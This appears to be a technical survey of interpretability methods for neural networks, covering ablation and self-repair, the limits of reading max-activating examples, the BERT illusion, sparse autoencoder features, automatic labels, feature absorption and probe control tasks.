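Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that compensate for an ablated one are already working against it in the undamaged model, rather than waiting until something breaks, as words like "backup" and "repair" suggest. They tested how Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict.

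The researchers shifted these neurons' activations in steps instead of deleting the neurons. The shifts went from the values on a true statement to those on its false counterpart, or the reverse. At each step, they measured how much 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. A standby component's contribution should stay flat until the signal is lost and then rise, while the contribution of a component that constantly opposes these neurons should change steadily from the first step. For 68 of the 81, the response fit a straight line with a reliable slope. Of these, 52 moved against the shifted neurons and 16 moved with them.

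This evidence supports constant opposition as a common mechanism, and copy suppression fits it well. The evidence is weaker for Ahmad and colleagues' claim to have found the single explanation of self-repair. They studied one task and selected components whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. In the IOI circuit, three of the ten heads they could test did not follow the straight-line rule.

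They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, while moving a neuron to its opposite value may not.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M after removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As these heads were removed one by one, the backups contributed more and copy suppression fell almost to zero. A second test kept the retrieval heads but stopped their output from reaching selected later heads directly. The copy-suppression heads responded, but the backups did not. The backups must therefore depend on something less direct than the missing output.

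Gong and colleagues use self-repair to find backup heads. They measure each head's effect before and after removing a known set of heads, then select the heads whose effect grows most. On the IOI circuit, this separated the documented backups from other heads far better than scores from the undamaged model did. When they tried the method on induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the selected heads completed the circuit better than random ones in every model, but in three models they were no better than the next-strongest induction heads.

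### When the two measures agree

Direct and total effects can also lead to the same conclusion. *Successor Heads* studies heads that continue a series, for example by making "Tuesday" more likely after "Monday". The researchers ablated one such head in Pythia-1.4B and measured what share of the total rise in prediction loss on ordinary text came from places where the text continued a series. When they replaced the head's output with outputs from other texts, the share was 33% for the direct effect and 30% for the total effect, but only 5.8% for the indirect effect.

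A researcher could conclude from either of the first two measures that continuing series is a large part of what this head does. But the percentages are shares of each effect, so they do not show that the two effects are equally large. The shares also agreed less closely, at about 38% and 27%, when average outputs were used as the replacement. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small is better evidence that the two effects can be similar in size, because most of its effect on the loss across web text is direct.

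The direct effect of a name mover measures its part in writing "Mary" in the undamaged model, while the total effect measures how the model would do without it, so neither number alone is "the importance" of the component. McGrath and colleagues leave open which component should get the credit when a second one would have made up for the loss of the first. Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about using ablation to decide which heads belong in a circuit. Since a few heads usually have most of the effect, partial repair rarely hides an important one, though it can put a borderline head on the wrong side of the cutoff. The name movers are an exception, because the repair was nearly complete on the IOI task.

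## Do the texts that most activate a neuron show what it represents?

People who study a single neuron usually begin by reading its top ten or twenty max-activating examples, the passages on which its activation is highest. They label the neuron with the theme they find in those passages, and can easily start treating that label as a fact about the model.

Reading the texts that most activate a neuron takes little compute and requires no hypothesis, and the lists often look coherent. Researchers still use this method. For example, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a language model to summarize, in fewer than ten words, the concept in the 20 sequences that most strongly activate a neuron.

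### How little of the neuron's activity the list covers

In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and based each neuron's label on top passages from a list of 20, or 0.04% of the collection. If each passage has 64 tokens, a neuron has 3.2 million activation values. If it is active on 1% of them, or 32,000, the peaks of the 20 listed passages are one in 1,600 of its active values. Even if those peaks are ten times as strong as the average of the others, they make up only about 0.6% of the neuron's total activation.

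A neuron's effect need not be proportional to its activation, so Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured the effect directly in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They set one neuron at a time to zero in ResNet-50, an image classifier with an older, non-transformer design, and recorded how the accuracy and loss changed on each test image. On average, the 15 images that most activated a neuron accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, the top 10% of images for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Those 15 images had nearly nine times the effect of 15 average ones, but they were too few to account for much of the total.

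The highest activation on the list is also only the highest for that collection of texts. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) searched for artificial input vectors that activate BERT's neurons as strongly as possible (*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*). These vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the most activating real word. They conclude that real words give an unfaithful picture of a neuron, but this inference is doubtful because the artificial vectors lie far from those of any real word and BERT never receives such input in normal use. The effect of replacing one collection of real text with another is a more practical concern.

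### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaningful neurons in BERT-base and at first seemed to find many. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model and kept one vector for each, made up of the 768 numbers that the last layer produces at the special token that opens the input. They call each of these numbers a neuron.

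The sentences came from four datasets:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia
- 203,736 sentences from a random part of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

The sentences that most activate neuron 221 follow a different pattern in each of three datasets, even though the model is the same. In the Quora questions, they ask what a song means, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears, and a reader would probably label the neuron "song titles". In the question-answering dataset, they begin with a date and report an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they describe characters taking something out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who used only one of the datasets would have good grounds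 for a confident label and no reason to suspect the other two patterns.

To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences. Each set was either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (which mixes all 768 numbers with random weights), or ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset the sentences came from but not whether the set was a top ten or a random selection.

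| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns also changed with the dataset. The annotators found an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, compared with the one or so that should appear if a neuron represented a single thing.

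### What the random directions show

The top ten sentences for random directions in BERT had a theme as often as those for real neurons, even though there are infinitely many such directions and nothing in the model distinguishes any one of them. The themes were also about equally strong, covering on average about 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons.

Finding a coherent list gives almost no reason to think that a neuron is a meaningful unit, because such a list was about equally likely for a direction that nobody believes to be a unit of the model. The low figure for random sentences doesn't change this, since it shows only that sorting sentences along any direction brings similar ones together.

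It is very unlikely that most of the 33 random directions lined up closely with meaningful features, even though a model may store many features along directions that don't match its neurons. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.04.

### Why almost any direction has a theme

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each dataset fills its own region of BERT's vector space, sentences with similar content lie close together within that region, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

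The first two causes together can produce the whole effect. In the invented example below, each sentence is a vector with two entries, and all sentences on the same topic have the same vector. A set of questions has songs at (4, 1), mathematics at (−1, 4) and dating at (−2, −3). An encyclopedia has dated events at (5, −2), school districts at (0, 5) and animal species at (−4, 0). A sentence's value along a direction is the dot product of its vector with the direction, so sentences on the topic farthest out in that direction rank highest.

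| Direction | Theme of the top questions | Theme of the top encyclopedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the first coordinate | Songs | Dated events |
| (0, 1), the second coordinate | Mathematics | School districts |
| (0.6, 0.8), a mixture | Songs | School districts |
| (−0.6, −0.8), a mixture | Dating | Animal species |

Every direction has a clear theme in each dataset, but the themes in the two columns are unrelated. The mixtures look as meaningful as the coordinates.

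The evidence that each dataset has its own region is strong, because a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector with high accuracy. To test the clustering, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the full space. If a theme comes from a cluster, the two sets of distances should have similar distributions. On a scale where identical distributions score 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for lists of top sentences with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both scores are very low, so the test only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that the patterns come mainly from clusters.

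A few unusual sentences also appear in the top-ten lists of many neurons. Among the Quora sentences, the 1% farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in these lists. One question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten of 56 neurons. These outliers don't explain the illusion, which persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10%. Still, when a newcomer keeps seeing the same sentence under different neurons, the repetition reflects how unusual the sentence is rather than what the neurons represent.

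As for the annotators, the most generous of the six reported 1.6 patterns per list on average and the strictest reported 0.56.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could represent a concept such as mathematics. A global concept has a direction along which sentences become more mathematical from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one dataset fills. A local concept is a cluster of mathematical sentences, with no direction that leads steadily towards more of them. People who label a neuron usually mean the global kind, but a list of the ten texts that most activate it can look the same in all three cases.

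The researchers looked for global concepts by using words as stand-ins. They sorted each dataset by a neuron's value, split it into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of pairs had one, but only 1.9% had one in all four datasets.

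A trend that someone finds on Quora has roughly a 7% chance of showing up in all four datasets. Even so, about 1.6% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in all four, compared with the 0.06% or so expected from the datasets' separate rates if they were unrelated. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions. The words that followed these directions most often were common ones such as "can", "is" and "was", which are very different from the topics that the top sentences suggest.

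A list of the ten most activating sentences can also hide global concepts. If a direction combines ten such concepts, each sentence may be an example of a different one, and a reader would see no pattern.

### How far the BERT result carries over

The study examined one model from 2018 and analysed only the last layer in detail, although an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same problem there. It used one vector per sentence, which may mix topics more than a vector for a single word would. The annotation covered only 25 neuron lists.

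The most important limit is that these neurons are numbers in BERT's final vector, not MLP neurons. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons, which sets them apart from arbitrary directions. No such function acts on the numbers in BERT's final vector, so there is little reason to expect them to be more interpretable than random directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, likewise found that individual coordinates of the residual stream in small Pythia language models were no more interpretable than random directions.

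*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than equally good circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. At least for this task, MLP neurons are much better units than those coordinates, so it would be a mistake to quote the 80% and 82% as if they applied to MLP neurons. The figures still show why a coherent list needs a comparison with random directions in the same layer, whatever the model.

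Even a coherent list that passes this comparison doesn't show what the neuron does at middling activations, or whether texts with the named property activate it at all.

### What the neuron does at middling values

Neuron 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing. Oikarinen and Weng found that it also responds, more weakly, to dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at the top images would label it "snow" and miss the dogs. Neuron 140 in the same part of the network responds to birds throughout its range, with different kinds of bird at different strengths, so the label from its top images still applies at lower activations.

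Neurons like 136 may be the more common kind. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports a manual inspection of 128 units in image networks, in which about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations found 31%. Some of the increase is expected, because searching more of the range gives more chances to find an unrelated concept.

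Similar cases occur in language models. Cunningham and colleagues plotted which tokens activate one coordinate of the residual stream. Apostrophes made up a large share of its highest values but only a very small share of the middling and low ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), which studied GPT-2 among other models, found that when a neuron responds to several concepts, each often has its own part of the neuron's activation range with limited overlap, though in some neurons the concepts overlapped completely.

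Each of these weaker responses may matter little, because a neuron at a tenth of its maximum writes a vector only a tenth as long into the residual stream, and some weak activation may be mere interference between features that share the neuron. The ResNet-50 figures suggest that the weaker responses matter a great deal in total, since 69% of a neuron's effect lay outside its top 10% of images. However, that total ignores whether each effect helped or harmed the prediction, so it also includes small random disturbances. A second theme at middling values shows that the label is incomplete, but one still has to test whether the model uses that theme. Middling values are still worth examining because, according to *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, they may help to locate confounding concepts, which happen to occur alongside the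 concept that a neuron is supposed to detect.

The remedy is to sample texts from the neuron's whole activation range, for example by dividing the span from zero to its maximum into ten bands and reading the same number of texts from each, along with some on which the neuron is inactive. A random sample would be less useful, because a neuron that is active on 1% of tokens would be inactive on nearly all of the sample. Equal sampling has its own distortion, since it draws as many texts from a band containing 20 as from one containing 20,000, so it helps to record how many texts each band contains.

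### Whether the named property activates the neuron

Someone using a top-twenty list labels a neuron by looking for what the texts have in common. The list leaves out texts that have the named property but don't activate the neuron, so it can't show that a label is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron fires only for the three pets. The labels "animal" and "pet" both fit all three pictures that activate it. Only the pictures missing from the top of the list, the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, show that "animal" is too broad.

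A fair score has to count both kinds of error. One option divides the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of the two. This gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", which is too narrow, and 0.5 for "animal", which is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scores that researchers use or could use for this purpose fall when a label is made much too narrow and when it is made much too broad. Only five passed both tests.

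*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the best-rated GPT-4 labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers wrote sentences that contained the property named by each label, and separately collected texts that activated the neuron. On average, 64% of the texts that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of the texts that activated a neuron fitted its label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The test counted any activation above zero as firing, which probably made the 50% figure lower than it would be with a higher threshold. A higher threshold would not change the result for "Thursday", because the neuron did not fire there at all.

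Adding random texts to the top ones rarely exposes such errors. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001" but fires only for "2000". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that five random texts include one is about 0.5%, and with a hundred it is still only about 10%. A much more efficient test is to write or search for texts that contain "2001" and see whether the neuron fires.

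The choice of contrasting texts also matters. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tests a label with 40 texts that fit it and 40 unrelated texts. For the pet neuron, this test would show that the label "animal" is too broad, because some of the 40 animal texts would be about bears and would not activate the neuron. It would not show that "dog" is too narrow, because all the dog texts would activate the neuron, the unrelated texts would not, and neither set would include cats. Texts that almost fit the label are therefore more informative than unrelated ones. For "days of the week", one could try months, public holidays and words that end in "day".

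### Testing a label on other data

Some researchers use text from a mixed collection to try to avoid the BERT illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token. The top prompts for these neurons came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets. Two sources are better than one but still few, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values only in one kind of text. Making a separate top list for each source is safer, because otherwise the source with the sentences that activate the neuron most strongly can fill the whole list.

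Labels can fail this kind of test even when they don't come from top examples. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) examined neurons whose activity predicts that a model is about to give a false answer. It covered six fields, including law, finance and computer code, in models with three to eight billion parameters. Classifiers built on the neurons from one field did not generalize to the others, so "hallucination neurons" was too broad a name.

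Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe a label that held up when tested in both directions in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of MLP neurons that repeatedly matter together, using ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. They then tested the groups on ten million new prompts from the same mix. One group of six neurons seemed to make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Of the 20,339 prompts on which the group passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

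That result alone doesn't answer the second question, since the neurons might matter for only a few uses of "an". So the researchers tested 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the group was active on them. When they set the six neurons to zero, the predictions usually changed a lot. For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice went from "essential" to "crucial". The median KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, was 4.99 (zero would mean no change). Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

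They also did the reverse, keeping only the six neurons and four others that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts, and removing the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the same six layers. The median divergence was then just 0.053. Removing the six made little difference on some prompts, mainly ones such as "to give you an", where the common phrase already makes "example" likely.

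The label applies to the group, not to any single neuron in it. When Shilov and colleagues kept only the group and then removed one neuron from it, the predictions barely changed, because the others could compensate. This group was also easier to label because "an" is easy to define and search for. Many of the other behaviours they found lack such a clear boundary, and they warn that their labels for those groups may be inaccurate or too broad.

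## Do sparse autoencoders and automatic labels remove the problem?

Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more likely than neurons to have a single meaning. But people still identify a feature mainly from a short label and the texts that activate it most, so they can repeat the mistakes they make with neurons. An SAE feature can also have gaps that don't exist in the language model itself, and its automatic label can be wrong.

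### How an autoencoder produces features

Given a vector x from the residual stream, an SAE's encoder computes one activation for each feature. Its decoder then adds up the features' vectors in proportion to these activations to produce a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature therefore has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the reconstruction. In the standard design, training minimises

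|x − x̂|² + λ Σ z_i

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Some newer designs instead limit how many features can be active. A typical SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, with perhaps 80 to 320 features active at each token.

If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, the features have to share neurons, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a large dictionary can have a separate entry for each. Cunningham and colleagues found SAE features easier to interpret than the coordinates of the residual stream. But the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, without reference to what they mean. Researchers hope that the model's own features are the ones that best meet this objective.

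In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each vector had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 entries. When all features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

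Random directions overlap much more in 100 dimensions than in 2,304, so this test may be harder than the real task. The test still shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well without finding the features that produced it.

### A feature page on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a public website with a page for each feature in many dictionaries. Feature 2801 in one of its dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B has the label "chance occurrences". The page credits the label to gemini-2.0-flash, a Google language model, and to a method called "np_max-act", which suggests that the model wrote it from the feature's max-activating examples.

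The texts come from 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens in total, from a version of the Pile. The feature is active on 0.021% of tokens, or about 440 tokens in a sample of that size. Feature 4281, which Neuronpedia labels "to be", is active on only 0.005%, or about 105 tokens. With so few, the sample may include none of the rarer contexts in which a feature fires. (The dictionary's name, "4-CLT-HP", probably refers to a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the SAE predicts the outputs of MLP layers instead of rewriting its own input, but people read its feature pages in the same way.)

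Each page also lists the ten tokens whose logits the feature raises most and the ten it lowers most. These lists usually come from applying the unembedding to the feature's decoder vector, so they measure only a direct effect, as direct logit attribution does. For the feature labelled "chance occurrences", the most-raised tokens include "InputBorder", "Personensuche" (German for "people search") and the fragment "otry". For "to be", most are names from code, such as "ContentAsync" and "SpringBootTest". The lowered tokens fit "to be" slightly better, since five of the ten are English words ending in "-ing", such as "making" and "doing".

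A newcomer might read too much into the ten highest-scoring tokens and conclude that the "to be" feature is about programming. The "4" in the dictionary's name probably means layer 4 of 26. If so, many later layers can use the feature's output before the model makes its prediction, and the direct effect may matter little. Any direction, even a random one, also has ten highest-scoring tokens in a vocabulary of about 256,000. These lists are more informative for features in late layers, especially when the tokens have an obvious theme.

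### How automatic labels are made and scored

In 2023, GPT-4 wrote labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It then used each label alone to guess the neuron's activations on a set of texts, and the label's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real values. Huang and colleagues report that each set had only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. About 1,700 of the 300,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8.

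Later methods replace the guessed activations with simpler judgements. In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and identifies which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. Korznikov and colleagues used a version of detection. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 top texts, and a second copy classified 50 texts that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random texts that did not. The score is the share of texts classified correctly, so random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

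Including weaker activations corrects one fault of a top-twenty list. But random texts still rarely include one that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, and a single such text could lower the score by only 0.01.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 GPT-4 labels that had scored at least 0.8 and found frequent errors in both directions. The correlation between their own accuracy measure and the GPT-4 score was −0.1, so among these labels, a higher score did not indicate a better label.

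They then tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they ranked neurons by label score, copied the top neurons' activations from one prompt to another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks this worked no better than copying the activations of the same number of random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts did much better, so selecting by label had missed neurons with larger effects.

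These results concern the neurons of a 2019 model and labels from 2023, so the error rates may not apply to SAE features or newer labels. But *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new SAE design, still leaves automatic label scores out of its evaluation because other researchers have questioned their reliability.

### Features that miss similar texts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature fires on new texts of the kind it seems to detect. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it, ten of them from the top of its activation range, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages on which it fires. In their example, the collected passages mention watermelons, and the new ones include a sorbet recipe and a watermelon-eating competition.

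Tian and colleagues did not show GPT-4.1-mini the feature's automatic label because, if they had, a failure could have come from either the label or the feature. In early trials, adding the label also made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think this was because some labels were too general.

In a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most of the features tested did well. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages used to test them, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. To check that the passages were fair, people rated them without knowing their source, and judged 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the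 features rather than the passages.

The 82 features are only 6% of the high-scoring ones, but the test favoured easy cases. Tian and colleagues excluded features for which they found fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when a passage was cut to about 21 tokens. This removed 79% of the sampled features. Rare features and those that depend on longer contexts may well do worse.

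Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. So the failure of a feature labelled "harmful requests" to fire on a request is weak evidence that the request is harmless, even if the texts that activate it most strongly are all harmful requests.

### A "starts with L" feature that is silent on "lion"

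Suppose one SAE feature fires on words that start with L and another fires on "lion". Both should fire on "lion", but the SAE can use fewer active features if it adds the "starts with L" direction to the lion feature's decoder vector and keeps the L feature silent on that word. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* uses this example to illustrate feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a more general one. The top texts for the L feature would all contain L words, and none would show that "lion" is an exception.

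Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove in a simplified setting that the training objective favours this. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. On "lion", the lion feature has activation 1 and the L feature has activation 1 − δ. The lion feature's decoder vector contains δ times the "starts with L" direction, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The average total activation, which the objective penalises, is

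p_lion (2 − δ) + p_other

where p_lion is how often "lion" occurs and p_other is how often other L words occur. If these are 5% and 20%, the average falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption. The SAE therefore reduces its penalty without reconstructing any less accurately.

Chanin and colleagues found a real case with the letter S. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream whether a token starts with S. In an SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 closely matches the probe's direction and fires on most S words, but not on "short". Feature 1085 fires on "short" and its variants instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction.

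They then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed one feature at a time. Removing feature 1085 lowered the model's preference for S far more than removing any other feature. After they took the probe's direction out of feature 1085's vector, removing the remainder had no significant effect. The model therefore contained and used the information that "short" starts with S, so the gap was in the SAE's description.

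Feature splitting is less misleading than absorption. In another SAE for the same model, one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Each still has a clear meaning, and together they cover the letter. With absorption, a reader has no simple way to predict which words a feature will miss.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B, with more in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only when the general feature is completely silent and one other feature clearly takes its place. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has moved the spelling information to another position by later layers. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests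 for SAEs, avoids this limit by measuring how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction instead of removing features.

Most of this evidence is about first letters, which are easy to check. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. The same incentive should apply wherever one concept implies another, as "dog" implies "animal", although the amount of absorption may differ. In the toy models, forcing each feature to use the same vector in the encoder and the decoder removed absorption, but it worsened reconstruction when features overlapped. The post does not test this fix on a real language model.

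### Good label scores from untrained transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a high label score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the trained token vectors.

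The control was the trained model run with a new random vector for every token each time it occurred, so that the input carried no information about the text. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens and had 64 times as many features as the model had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 100 random features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

For Pythia-6.9B, the label scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random models. The gap in label scores was wider for small models. This is consistent with an earlier study in which label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

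Random transformers can produce features that are easy to label because a given word always enters the model as the same vector, and random layers preserve much of that pattern. In one random version of Pythia-6.9B, one feature activated on the word "tasks" in all of its top texts, and its label described nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs. The label is roughly right, but the feature reflects the input text rather than anything the model learned.

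Other labels were wrong. One feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described people or entities that possess something or have authority over it.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained models from the random ones. They calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens in the texts that activated it most. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in the random models it stayed low because most features responded to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

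Heap and colleagues first released the paper under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title focuses on the scores instead. The paper explicitly does not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the labelling method.

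A high label score is therefore evidence that a short description predicts when a feature fires, but not that training created the feature or that the model uses it. Similarly, a coherent list of top sentences did not distinguish BERT's neurons from random directions. The objection is strongest for a feature that responds to one word, since a random network can easily produce such a feature. A feature that responds to the same idea in many different words is harder to explain without training.

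### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one version, the decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned as usual. In another, the encoder vectors stayed random. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder vectors could change, but their cosine similarity with their starting values had to stay at or above 0.8.

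The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance, versus 85%, and their labels scored 0.88, versus 0.90. They also did about as well in a test of editing facts, which checks, for example, whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

The soft-frozen decoder's good results do not show that random features are as good as trained ones, because the decoder still had plenty of room to learn. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

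The versions with fully random parts are a better test, and they did worse on most measures. They explained only 58% to 60% of the variance. They scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained SAEs. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7.

But on one common test, the random decoder made no difference. The test picks the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies them. With 225 features active at a time, SAEs with random decoders and fully trained ones both scored 0.70, while guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. So when a newcomer searches a large dictionary and finds a feature that tracks a concept, the match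 alone is weak evidence that the model represents the concept with that feature.

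## When is a pattern found on one dataset a fact about the mechanism?

A researcher who finds a pattern in a model's activations might claim that the activations predict some property of the text, that the model uses this property to produce its output, or that it also does so on other inputs. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, the "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 Small predicted failures on the Mary-and-John task, but removing the feature did not prevent them. Newcomers often show only that a property can be predicted from the activations, then describe it as part of how the model works.

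### What a probe's accuracy measures

Someone might train a probe by collecting a model's vectors for thousands of words, labeling each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and fitting a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors. Tagging new text correctly 97% of the time would not by itself show that the model represents parts of speech.

But the probe also learns from the labels. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can tell which word it has been given can memorise one tag per word and do well, even if the vectors contain nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb.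 A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. They call this a control task, and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
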